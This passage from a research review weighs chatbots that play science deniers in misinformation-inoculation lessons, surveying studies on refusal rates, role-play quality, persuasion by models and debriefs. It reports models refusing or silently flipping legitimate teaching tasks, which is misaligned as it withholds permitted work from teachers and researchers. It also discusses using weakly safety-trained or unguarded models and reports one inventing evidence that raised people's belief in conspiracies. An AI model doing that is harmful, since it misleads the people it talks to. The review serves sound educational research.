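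There is also some evidence from models asked to write misinformation. In *Limited Effectiveness of LLM-based Data Augmentation for COVID-19 Misinformation Stance Detection*, Choi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) asked four models for tweets about false COVID-19 claims, to train a program that sorts posts by whether they support or oppose a claim. According to an automatic refusal detector, GPT-4o refused 3.8% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 4.6%, Qwen2.5 7B 12.6% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 18.7%. Some of the requests were for tweets that opposed the claims, so the refusal rates for actual misinformation may be higher.

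They also describe "task flipping", where the model writes the tweet but argues the other side. They asked GPT-4o four times for a tweet supporting the claim that a bowl of freshly boiled garlic cures the coronavirus. It did so three times. In the fourth tweet, it praised garlic's flavour and told readers to stick to science. One example can't establish a rate, but it shows that a model can flip a task it completes on other attempts.

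Choi and colleagues blame safeguards for part of their disappointing results. Among the four models they tested, those that refused less often also produced better programs, with GPT-4o best on both measures and GPT-3.5 Turbo worst. This is weak evidence, because there were only four models and they differ in many other ways. Inserting random punctuation into real tweets, which involves no language model and no safeguards, also made the program worse. The researchers would like models with adjustable safeguards for this kind of work, and a teacher using a denier character probably would too.

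### Does safety training make villains harder to play?

Even when a model stays on the right side of the argument, it may act the part badly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with a benchmark called Moral RolePlay. It has 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The model receives a description of the character and the scene, along with an instruction to perform as an expert actor, and continues the story. Another language model then looks for moments where the character acts out of character and gives each one between 1 and 5 penalty points. The score is

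S = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*M* + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the total of the penalty points, *M* is the largest single penalty and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks ten times and makes two slips worth 4 points each gets 5 − 4 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 2.1.

The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop was between good characters and selfish ones, and villains scored only slightly lower than egoists. In one scene, two scheming rulers from a fantasy novel are supposed to outwit each other, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and threats. A flat-earther played this way would rant at the student instead of building an argument with a flaw for the student to find.

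Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training. This is plausible, since developers train models to avoid deceit and manipulation, but the study doesn't establish it. Doing so would require comparing versions of the same model with and without safety training, as Zahraei and colleagues did, and Yi and colleagues tested only finished models. Their main evidence is that the Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training, rank near the top for general chat but between 10th and 16th out of 18 as villains. However, the two lowest-ranked villains are DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, and Yi and colleagues don't present either model as especially safety-trained.

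The results for individual traits don't fit the explanation well either. Negative traits lost more points than positive ones on average, 3.41 against 3.16. But paragons lost more points over loyalty (3.43) than villains did over cruelty (3.33), and no developer trains a model to avoid loyalty. Schemers may be harder to write because they want one thing while saying another. They may also be rarer in the stories that models learn from. Villains make up only 2.6% of the characters in the collection that the benchmark draws on.

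A flat-earther doesn't have to be a villain. Most of the relatives students will argue with believe what they say, so the character could be a kind, stubborn uncle who has watched too many flat-earth videos. Models play flawed but good characters like him almost as well as they play paragons. A con man who knows the earth is round is the kind of character they play worst.

### Safety-trained models in the role

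In some experiments closer to the real task, safety-trained models mostly gave the false answers that suited their characters. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used three ordinary open-weight models with safety training, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, to generate falsehoods for testing programs that detect when a model is lying. A short system prompt gave the model one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician, without telling it what to answer. When asked about the moon landing, the conspiracy theorist replied that the government had filmed it on a secret Hollywood set.

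The dataset covers about 1,500 questions that all three models answered in character. It gives no success rate, because the researchers reworked the questions and prompts when a model failed and discarded the failures. The answers show that three well-known safety-trained models will play a flat-earther without a refusal or a label, though only for one sentence at a time.

The best source on whole conversations is *It's the Thought that Counts* by Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025). They had one model try to persuade another, which played a sceptical user, of 600 statements, including 100 conspiracy theories. A third model judged whether each reply attempted persuasion, and a separate check identified refusals. Most cases of softening and reversal would count as no attempt. Most of the models argued for nearly all the conspiracy theories, but a few, including OpenAI's o3 and Meta's small Llama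 3.1 8B, refused some of them. In a five-week student project in 2026, Begmuratov ran the conspiracy part of the test on four open-weight models, which tried to persuade in 85% to 100% of cases.

But over ten turns, the persuaders made fewer attempts to persuade as the conversations drifted into side topics or the persuader began flattering the user. Kowal and colleagues therefore stopped their main test after three turns. The student in the belief-level example needed four moves to win, so such drift could easily spoil a lesson without a refusal to alert the builder.

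Newer models also differ more from one another. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on statements about escaping human control, where earlier models almost never refused. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. In the conspiracy experiments with human participants, GPT-4o followed the researchers' instructions, unlike the later GPT-5.2.

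At a refusal rate of 15%, only about 20% of ten-reply conversations (0.85¹⁰) would contain no refusals if refusals were independent. They probably cluster by topic, though, which would mean that some characters work throughout and others fail at the first line. A teacher can't tell from an average over 100 conspiracy theories which kind the flat-earther is.

The lowest refusal rates come from *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (October 2026), in which Yu, Wang and colleagues told ten models to write posts supporting 540 made-up claims. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, never refused. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 times (2.4%) and Claude Opus 5 three times (0.6%).

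Most of these posts are very different from vaccine denial, so the figures provide almost no evidence about whether safety training still interferes with a character who opposes vaccines. One post announces a Xiaomi fitness band that doesn't exist, and another announces a made-up Amazon drone project. Safety training has little reason to target such claims, and a model may not even recognise them as false.

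The study's results are more useful for a flat-earther character, because a quarter of its claims (135) are impossible, such as the claim that a paper has found the largest prime number. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a confident post supporting that claim, even though Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago that there are infinitely many primes. The claim is about as far from accepted knowledge as a flat earth, and just as harmless. The study counted refusals only in each model's opening post, so it doesn't show how often a model softened its claim or gave up later.

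GPT-5.5 appears both here and in Kanke's benchmark. It wrote all 540 false posts, but it refused nearly every request from someone who admitted wanting to manipulate an opponent, even when the claim was about the capital of Japan. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an openly manipulative purpose triggers more refusals than a false claim does. That would help teachers, who can truthfully state a harmless purpose.

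### Alternatives to a weakly safety-trained model

A teacher who wants students to practise on a denier has at least four options.

| Option | Can it respond to the student's own words? | Has a person checked the lines? | Likeliest problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly safety-trained model | Yes | No | New falsehoods that nobody planned to correct |
| Safety-trained model that knows the purpose | Yes | No | Labels, softened claims, refusals on some topics |
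| Human-written dialogue | Only where the writer foresaw them | Yes | No suitable reply to an unexpected argument |
| Character limited to true but cherry-picked facts | Yes | Only if a person writes the list of facts | The model adds the context that the character should leave out |

Telling a safety-trained model the purpose is the easiest option to try. The system prompt can truthfully say that the students know the character is wrong and that the class will go over its errors afterwards. Kanke's figures suggest that this prevents most refusals, though labels can still appear. At least one other teaching tool, MindFort, runs on GPT-4o, so safety training doesn't rule this out in practice.

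Human-written dialogue, as in *Cranky Uncle*, gives the teacher the most control, but students mostly choose from a menu. As a compromise, people could write the flat-earther's arguments and use a language model only to work out which argument the student has just answered. The model would then never have to write a falsehood, so it would have nothing to refuse or soften. The seminar's evolution group already had a suitable list of arguments. The character would sound stiffer, and it would need a stock reply for students who say something new.

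A character limited to true facts misleads by leaving out others. The flat-earther can truthfully say that bathwater lies level, that the horizon looks straight from the beach, and that people have photographed a city's skyline from so far across a lake that the curve of the earth should hide it. The student has to supply what's missing, for example that air bends light over cold water and brings distant buildings into view. Researchers who study persuasion call an instruction to use only accurate claims a truth constraint.

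This option is good practice for real arguments, since a lot of climate denial consists of accurate numbers from a carefully chosen stretch of years. It also leaves students with fewer false facts. But it covers only part of FLICC. Cherry picking works well, and so do some logical fallacies, because a false conclusion can be drawn from a true premise. Conspiracy theories work poorly, because a character limited to true facts can say very little to support them. The model's facts may also be wrong, so somebody has to check them or write the list.

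Most weakly safety-trained models are small or old, and small models make more mistakes that aren't part of the lesson. A student can refute the flat-earther's claim about water but still come away with a wrong figure for the height of a satellite. The FaithConflict results also show that little safety training doesn't guarantee that a model will keep arguing for the falsehood.

### Which lessons need one

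Worksheets, quizzes and single examples don't require a model with little safety training. Safety-trained models readily write them when the prompt states the purpose, and the labels help.

A live debate with a flat-earther, or with someone who thinks birds aren't real, probably doesn't require a model with little safety training either. Safety-trained models already play flat-earthers one sentence at a time, and most will write posts supporting impossible claims. None of these studies tested a full flat-earth debate, but drifting out of character over many turns looks like a bigger risk than refusal. It isn't clear that removing safety training would prevent this. For climate and evolution, a teacher can try a safety-trained model first and fall back on cherry-picked facts if that fails.

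The need for a model with little safety training is most plausible in long debates about vaccines, incel ideology or conspiracy theories that target a group of people, where the character has to repeatedly assert dangerous falsehoods. Developers have the most reason to guard these subjects, and newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuse more on conspiracy theories than their predecessors did. Gemini 3 Pro would probably still comply, but a school that must keep these conversations on its own machines for privacy can't use it. The school has to choose among open-weight models, and if the safety-trained ones fail on its topic, one with little safety training is a reasonable choice.

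The Magdeburg and Berlin seminar had another reason to avoid a safety-trained model, which Siegert and colleagues don't mention. If the groups had shared one, the incel group might have spent the term working around refusals while the bird group got none, which would have made the contest unfair.

Lessons about language models themselves are a separate case. If students give the same character to two models to see what safety training does, one of the models must have little safety training.

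## Whether learners get better at judging information

A chatbot that stays in character is useful only if arguing with it teaches people something they can use elsewhere. Siegert and colleagues report no learning results from their seminar, so the evidence has to come from experiments on inoculation in general and from a few projects that used language models.

### Warning, dose, refutation, practice

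A full inoculation includes a warning before the weakened argument and practice after its refutation. In a flat-earth lesson, the teacher first warns the class that the character will use tricks. After the students refute the character's argument, they look for the same kind of trick in an argument about vaccines.

The warning matters because people rarely prepare to defend beliefs that nobody attacks. In McGuire's experiments, people who had seen weakened arguments against a belief resisted a later strong attack on it better than people who had only read arguments supporting it.

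An improvising chatbot may well present misinformation at full strength, since the models in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* raised belief in the theories they argued for. In a classroom, any weakening comes mostly from students knowing that the chatbot's character is wrong and having read about its tricks. This lowers their trust in the speaker but leaves the argument as strong as before. A student who can't explain why a distant skyline is visible across a lake may leave with a better argument for a flat earth than they had before. How much the misinformation should be weakened also depends on the student, because a twelve-year-old may be unable to answer an argument that a physics undergraduate finds silly.

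A realistic opponent could make the warning more believable and the practice more like facing real misinformation. Experiments are needed to test whether this added realism improves learners' judgement, and the answer depends on what they measure.

### Telling skill from suspicion

If a test contains only false claims, someone who calls everything false gets full marks. Signal detection theory separates this kind of suspicion from skill. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* explains that the theory grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator can catch more planes either by reading the screen better or by raising the alarm at every blip.

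Let *H* be the share of false items that a learner calls false, and *F* the share of true items that the learner calls false. Then

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −0.5[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.30) is about −0.52. The first measure, d′, is discrimination, the ability to tell true from false. It is zero for someone who calls the same share of true and false items false. The second, c, is response bias. It is zero for someone who leans neither way, and negative for someone who leans towards calling items false.

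Suppose a learner judges 100 false claims and 100 true ones before a lesson, and another 200 of the same difficulty afterwards. The last column shows a lesson that worked better.

| | Before | After a lesson that raises suspicion | After a lesson that raises skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H*, false items called false | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| *F*, true items called false | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| d′ | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.37 |
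| c | 0.00 | −0.32 | −0.16 |
| Correct answers out of 200 | 140 | 138 | 150 |

After either lesson, the learner catches ten more falsehoods. In the middle column, the learner also rejects twelve more true claims, so discrimination (d′) stays at about 1.05 and the learner gets slightly more answers wrong than before. In the last column, the learner rejects no more true claims than before, but c still falls, as it does in the middle column, because the learner calls more claims false overall. A fall in c is therefore a bad sign only if d′ hasn't risen.

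Many studies ask people to rate items on a scale from 1 to 7 instead of judging them true or false. Researchers can calculate the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item as more believable than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 50%. A d′ of 1.05 corresponds to about 77% if the bell-curve assumption behind d′ holds.

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People were good at telling true news from false, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. A lesson that only makes students more suspicious therefore adds to the error they were already more likely to make, which is doubting true news.

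### A chatbot against reading and writing

The closest thing to a test of the denier chatbot is a study of MindFort, a website where a chatbot named Forty challenges people's accurate beliefs. *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 61 adults recruited online, excluding four others who failed an attention check. Each person took four lessons, on binge drinking, dental hygiene, protecting nature, and exercise and mental health. They prepared for one by reading an essay supporting the truth, for another by writing refutations of four misconceptions, and for a third by talking to Forty. They had no preparation for the fourth. The researchers varied which method went with which topic.

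Every lesson ended with an attack, a five-paragraph essay that misused citations to argue against the truth. Participants rated how certain they were of the truth on a 15-point scale at the start, just before the attack and just after it.

Forty, which ran on GPT-4o, first took the side of the misconception, then pushed participants to find evidence against it. This could backfire. When one participant said that the harm from brushing your teeth depends on the toothpaste, Forty asked how they could check. The participant found that some whitening toothpastes can damage enamel. Szabó and colleagues rightly count this as a success for independent thinking, but the participant had also found some support for the misconception, and Forty had to add that regular brushing still matters.

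The table shows the average change in certainty, in points on the scale.

| Preparation | During preparation | From the attack | Over the whole lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | −2.18 | −2.23 |
| Reading | +0.29 | −1.80 | −0.54 |
| Writing | −0.34 | −1.62 | −1.64 |
| Chatbot | +0.24 | −0.50 | −1.35 |

The attack lowered certainty by about half a point among people who had talked to Forty and by more than two points among people who had no preparation. That difference was statistically significant (p = .001) and of medium size (r = 0.33, where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.5 large). The chatbot's advantages over reading and over writing were smaller (r = 0.2 for both) and not significant.

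Szabó and colleagues also report that the chatbot beat reading (p = .004) and writing (p = .033) after adjusting for each person's natural susceptibility. For each treatment, they subtracted the certainty that the same person lost without preparation. This shouldn't change a comparison between two treatments, because the same number is subtracted from both. The new result probably comes from removing outliers, which can exclude different people from each analysis.

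The outliers probably also explain why the columns don't add up. A gain of 0.24 followed by a loss of 0.50 should leave the chatbot at −0.26 for the whole lesson, but the reported figure is −1.35. Reading did best over the whole lesson. A further analysis that allowed for differences between people and topics found no significant benefit from any treatment. The estimated advantage over no preparation was 0.32 points for the chatbot (p = .39) and 0.45 for reading. MindFort provides some evidence that talking to a chatbot is better than doing nothing, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is better than a good essay.

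The first column gives the best available evidence on whether Forty's arguments were too strong. If they had been, people would have become less certain while talking to Forty. On average, people became slightly more certain, though one participant reported having lost "a little confidence". Writing refutations of a bare list of misconceptions lowered certainty, even though nobody was arguing for them. A friendly chatbot that helps the learner can apparently keep its arguments weak enough to avoid lowering certainty, at least on topics where most people start with the right answer.

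Forty's attack may even have been too weak. Szabó and colleagues noticed that Forty's obviously helpful manner made its arguments less threatening, and inoculation is thought to need some threat. They suggest using two chatbots, one that attacks the learner's beliefs and one that helps the learner respond. The attacker would then have to stay in character like a flat-earther, so safety training might start to matter.

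The attack immediately followed the preparation. Szabó and colleagues point out that resistance usually grows after a delay, so the experiment may understate the benefit, but it also can't show whether the benefit lasts. The attack used the same four misconceptions as the preparation, so the experiment didn't test whether people could spot a trick in a new subject. Participants also never had to judge a persuasive essay that was true, so those who had simply learned to distrust essays would have appeared resistant to misinformation.

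### When students run the bots

In Capture the Narrative, 108 student teams from 18 Australian universities spent four weeks building bots to influence a presidential election in the fictional Republic of Kingston. The voters were 4,000 simulated citizens run by language models. They read posts on a made-up social network, changed their minds and voted at the end. Each team could run up to 40 bots to support its assigned candidate, and the bots wrote 7,068,206 posts, about 60% of everything on the network.

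The organisers surveyed 256 students beforehand and 83 afterwards. Students' confidence in their ability to spot bots didn't change significantly and stayed at the neutral midpoint of the scale. Their views on how common or influential bots are didn't change either. *On Capturing the Narrative* describes the confidence result as contrary to what inoculation theory predicts.

No one tested whether the students could spot bots, and their confidence is a poor measure of that skill. After exposure to seven million bot posts, they might have become both better at spotting bots and more aware of how hard it is. When the survey asked whether they could tell rival teams' bots from the simulated citizens, 40% thought they could, 27% reported difficulty and 32% gave a neutral answer. The paper reports that 59% could not, but that figure includes the neutral answers.

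The competition also gave them little reason to learn. It had no phase in which teams defended against other teams' bots, and its scoring rewarded likes and reposts. Seven students described switching to spam, some after planning something subtler. The organisers intend to add a defensive phase and to reward lasting changes of opinion over volume.

The change in students' expected guilt is more worrying. Before the competition, they typically agreed that they would feel guilt, regret or shame about deliberately spreading misinformation and would want to correct it. Afterwards, they were typically neutral or disagreed. These changes were all statistically significant, but students' stated views on what they would be willing to do hardly changed. The organisers suggest that a competitive game with no real victims can reduce people's discomfort with deceiving others.

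Students may also have answered the second survey with the game in mind, where there is little reason to feel guilty about misleading a simulated voter. There was no comparison group. Of the students who took the first survey, 67.5% didn't complete the second. Those who left had similar technical skills to those who stayed, but they may have felt differently about deception. Dropout can't have produced the fall by itself, because the analysis compares the same students before and after, but it could have hidden students who felt worse and left.

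This finding applies more to games like *Bad News*, where the player deceives others, than to arguing against a flat-earth chatbot, where the student deceives no one. It also applies to the students in Magdeburg and Berlin, who spent a term making a science denier more convincing. A teacher who runs a similar seminar could ask the class the questions about guilt before and after it.

### Sharper judgement or more cynicism

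Researchers disagree about whether inoculation helps people tell true news from false. The dispute began with *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar five-minute game about COVID-19. Early studies mostly looked at whether players rated false news as less reliable after playing, and some left out the ratings of true news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five of these studies with signal detection methods in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (2023).

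In one study, 96 people played *Bad News*. Their chance of rating a true item above a false one rose from 73% to 75%, which was not a significant change. Their bias towards calling news false rose from 0.07 to 0.24, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is the maximum. A control group barely changed. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that, when the true and false items are comparable, the games make people more suspicious of all news but no better at telling true from false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, which tested the game on new participants, reached a similar conclusion.

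The results are more favorable to the game in the largest of the five datasets, which covers 13,564 players from the study by Roozenbeek and van der Linden. After playing, people called true news true about as often as before and believed less of the false news, as in the last column of the worked example. Their chance of ranking a true item above a false one rose from 88% to 91%. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham consider this effect almost negligible, and the study had no control group. Still, it is a gain in skill, and nearly all the other samples were far smaller.

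Two larger analyses have since reached opposite conclusions. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which supports the defenders, combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which supports the critics, combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. It found no improvement in discrimination from prebunking, and people became more likely to call things false.

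Both analyses have weaknesses. Stafford points out that all 33 experiments in the defenders' analysis come from their own research group. If those experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines that are too easy to spot, adding more of them doesn't correct it. The analysis still left Stafford more inclined to believe that inoculation works. The critics' analysis combines inoculation with other methods, including media literacy training and writing letters to older people, so its average may hide the effect of a method that works.

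Stafford also cites *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) as independent evidence against inoculation. But that study examined fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation rather than inoculation, with 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The independent test of *Bad News* is better evidence for the critics.

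The choice of test items could explain part of the disagreement. In one experiment that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, players became clearly more suspicious of one set of headlines, but their suspicion of another set hardly changed. The American Psychological Association warns in its consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, that a study's design can itself produce general scepticism, for example by including more false items than true ones. People who see mostly false headlines may reasonably start to expect them.

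The most relevant result for a climate lesson is from *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*. One of its inoculations, which focused on accuracy, made people better at recognising false statements in favour of delaying climate action, but the effect was tiny (0.11 standard deviations). Their judgements of true statements didn't change meaningfully, even when those statements also favoured delay, so the improvement didn't come with added cynicism.

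On this evidence, inoculation probably improves discrimination slightly, and it sometimes also makes people more suspicious. The critics' analysis also found that paying people for correct answers improved discrimination without making them more suspicious. Some of the apparent lack of skill may therefore be a lack of effort, and a marked test might achieve part of the improvement that a chatbot is meant to produce.

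### Teaching the tricks without teaching distrust

The newest large experiment is closer to a FLICC lesson, because it taught people a list of persuasion techniques. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, took 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages and used a language model and human coders to sort their techniques into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Fear, conspiracy theories and made-up information tended to appear together.

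Guo and colleagues then randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions. The full briefing taught the 13 groups, gave practice on three claims with feedback, and added a reminder that a persuasive technique doesn't make a claim false. The other conditions were the techniques without the reminder, the reminder alone, a prompt to think about accuracy, and no briefing. Everyone rated how believable they found 20 claims, 7 true and 13 false, on a scale from 1 to 7. The main measure was the discernment gap, the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones.

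The full briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .39). The chance of ranking a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80%, but this was a secondary measure and the rise was only just significant. The briefing widened the gap more for unfamiliar claims (0.42 points) than for familiar ones (0.04 points). That makes sense, because someone who knows the facts doesn't need to look for tricks. However, participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, so the briefing could have affected their answers.

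The evidence that the briefings did not make people cynical is stronger. Average belief in true claims was almost identical under all five briefings, between 5.08 and 5.09. This is reassuring because nearly two-thirds of the claims were false, which could have made people suspicious of all of them. However, a language model wrote all the false claims, and people who received the technique briefings were less likely to finish (85%, against 92%), so those who stayed may have been more motivated.

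Guo and colleagues tested language models in the same way, and the reminder that persuasion doesn't prove a claim false made a difference for one of them. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the techniques without the reminder, its ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, and its discernment gap halved from 0.88 to 0.44. With the reminder, the gap grew. The experiment found no such effect in people, but a teacher can add the reminder in one sentence.

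A debate with a denier character probably needs accurate claims mixed in more than a worksheet does. The flat-earther is always wrong, so a student can do well by rejecting everything it says, a habit that raises *F*. Driscoll and Kumar's tool avoids this problem by giving an accurate biography half the time. A chatbot lesson could do the same if some characters defended a surprising truth, such as that hot water can sometimes freeze faster than cold, and students didn't know in advance which characters were right. Students would still have to know that some characters were wrong, or the exercise would deceive them.

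Guo and colleagues also gave their list of techniques to a language model that was writing false claims, and the claims became slightly more believable, rising from 2.68 to 2.94 on the seven-point scale. Language models posing as members of the public gave the ratings, so people might react differently. Still, telling a character which techniques to use, as the seminar's students did with FLICC, may make its misinformation more believable as well as easier to label.

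### The missing comparison

Most teaching games on misinformation have little evidence behind them. In *The Landscape of Misinformation Literacy Games*, Abed, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) found 54 such games, of which only 30 had a peer-reviewed paper and 17 had a numerical measure of learning. An earlier review they describe covered 15 papers on 12 games. The typical study in that review had 196 participants who played for 15 minutes, and only two studies included anyone under 18. Evidence from adults paid to answer online surveys is a weak basis for a secondary school lesson.

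Studies of inoculation in general also tend to stop too early to show whether its effects last. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Thirty-five of the studies measured the effect immediately, and only 12 reported how well people told credible information from misinformation. Abed and colleagues do cite research in which *Bad News* increased resistance to misinformation for up to three months.

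None of these studies compared a weakly safety-trained chatbot with a guarded one. MindFort used only GPT-4o, and the games mostly used fixed text. The argument for a model that never breaks character depends on the assumption that a more persistent opponent teaches more, which these experiments didn't test. A less persistent one could teach more, because weaker students may need a guarded model's labels.

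A fair comparison would have both models play the same flat-earth character and randomly assign students to one of the models, a good essay, or no lesson. Some weeks later, the students would judge equal numbers of true and false claims on subjects the lesson hadn't covered. They should also argue with a person playing a denier, because rating headlines and answering someone in conversation are different skills.

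The trial would have to be large. The full playbook briefing had an estimated effect of 0.15 standard deviations, and detecting an effect that size with 80% probability takes about 700 people per group. Guo and colleagues had about 150. The difference between two chatbots is probably smaller than the difference between a briefing and nothing, so a single seminar would almost certainly have too few people to detect it.

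## How far the chatbot persuades its users, and whether correction undoes it

A student who debates a chatbot playing a flat-earther also hears its arguments for a flat earth, and may come to believe some of them. A teacher therefore needs to know how much such a chatbot persuades people and whether a later correction undoes the effect. The most direct evidence comes from *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, which researchers posted in January 2026 and had extended to four studies with 3,996 Americans by July. The participants weren't in a lesson, and nobody warned them that the chatbot might mislead them.

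### Arguing for and against the same theories

The researchers asked each participant to describe a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and to rate how likely it was to be true, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They analysed only people who answered between 25 and 75, which left out firm believers and firm sceptics. They randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. Participants rated the theory again after a conversation in which they could send at most ten messages.

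Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Study 2 repeated this with ordinary GPT-4o. Study 3 used ordinary GPT-4o with a truth constraint, an instruction to use only accurate claims.

| Model | Average change when it argued for the theory | Average change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
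| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o with a truth constraint | +4.55 | −11.2 |

In the first two studies, the model was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at refuting it. The difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4o with and without safeguards was small enough to be chance. An automated judge found that the version without safeguards tried to persuade in 97% of its opening replies in favour of a theory, and the ordinary version did so equally often. A teacher using GPT-4o would therefore not have made it more persuasive by choosing the version without safeguards. Safety training also doesn't protect students from being persuaded if the model agrees to argue for the theory.

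Newer models may not argue for the theory when asked. The July version reports that GPT-5.2 tried to do so only 21.4% of the time. The other 78.6% may include neutral answers and arguments against the theory as well as refusals, since all three count as failures. However, Kowal and colleagues found in their own tests that Google's Gemini has become more likely to comply.

The first three studies had no control group, so part of each change could come from rating the same statement twice. That part is probably small, because in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), the ratings of conspiracy believers who talked to an AI about unrelated topics fell by only 1.4 points.

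The effect varied widely between theories and between people. In Study 1, belief rose by about 20 points for theories about COVID-19 and by 14 for theories about the Kennedy assassination. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the chatbot described supposed classified documents and laboratory findings. Changes that large were unusual. About 8% of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued for a theory, and 16% did when it argued against one.

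People also liked the misleading chatbot better. They rated it as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger, and they thought it gave them more new information. Their trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 among people who had heard the theory refuted. The researchers suggest that the misleading chatbot seemed more agreeable because it confirmed something people already half believed.

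Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered also rose. An inoculation lesson is meant to do the reverse and build resistance that carries over to new subjects.

### Misleading people with accurate facts

Study 3 is the best test of one alternative to a weakly safety-trained model, a character limited to true but cherry-picked facts. The truth constraint cut the rise in belief to 4.55 points and left the model's ability to refute theories almost unchanged. An AI fact-checker scored every claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy. The average for the chatbot that argued for theories rose from 77 in Study 2 to 90 in Study 3, about the same as for the one that argued against them.

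However, part of the improvement came from the character breaking down. The model tried to persuade in only about 85% of its conversations in favour of a theory. The researchers read the 60 conversations in which it hadn't, and found that it often began by defending the theory, then argued against it once it started presenting accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. If *x* is the average rise in the others, then

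0.85*x* − 0.15 × 14.4 = 4.55

which gives a rise of about 8 points. A truth-constrained character that stays in role therefore keeps roughly two-thirds of the effect that ordinary GPT-4o had. The January version of the paper describes this as a 67% reduction, but the averages fit much better with 67% remaining.

Accurate claims were also persuasive without the constraint. In the quarter of Study 1's pro-theory conversations with the highest accuracy scores, belief still rose by 13.4 points. The researchers call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression, as with the flat-earther's photograph of a skyline across a lake.

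This option is therefore less safe than it looks. Students will come away with fewer false facts, but they may still believe the false conclusion. A teacher who checks the character's claims one by one will find nothing false, so the correction has to supply the missing context.

### What the debrief contained and what it did

Everyone who had heard arguments for a theory then went through a debrief. It started with a screen explaining that the AI might have given them false or misleading information and that the study was about AI persuasion. Participants had to answer questions to show they had understood this. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the full transcript of the first conversation. Its instructions were to acknowledge the experience without judging the person, pick out each false claim, correct it with specific facts and offer ways of thinking critically in future.

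The debrief brought belief down to about 6 points below its starting level in Study 1 and about 3 points below in Study 2. The debrief chatbot in Study 1 ran on the same unguarded model that had just argued for the theory, so whether that model misled or corrected people depended on its instructions.

The result is encouraging, but refutation alone lowered belief more. People who heard only the refutation ended 12.1 points below their starting level, while those who heard the case for the theory before the correction ended only about half as far below theirs. If the aim is only to lower belief in a false theory, a teacher would do better to refute it directly. Letting a denier argue first makes sense only if it helps students resist later misinformation better, which these studies didn't test.

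It's also unclear which part of the debrief worked, since nobody received the screen without the conversation. Participants had just learned that the first chatbot had misled them, so they could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for. They gave a third rating only to the theory they had discussed, so nobody knows whether the debrief also reversed the rise in other conspiracy beliefs, or whether people went on trusting AI more than before.

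The most serious gap is that none of the four studies reports a later follow-up. All the ratings came from a single session, which lasted less than half an hour on average, so they don't show whether the correction still held a week later.

### Whether corrections last

*Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* points out that researchers often assume a debrief undoes the harm of misleading content, although there is little evidence on whether it does. Two studies of a different kind of falsehood checked this later, with good results.

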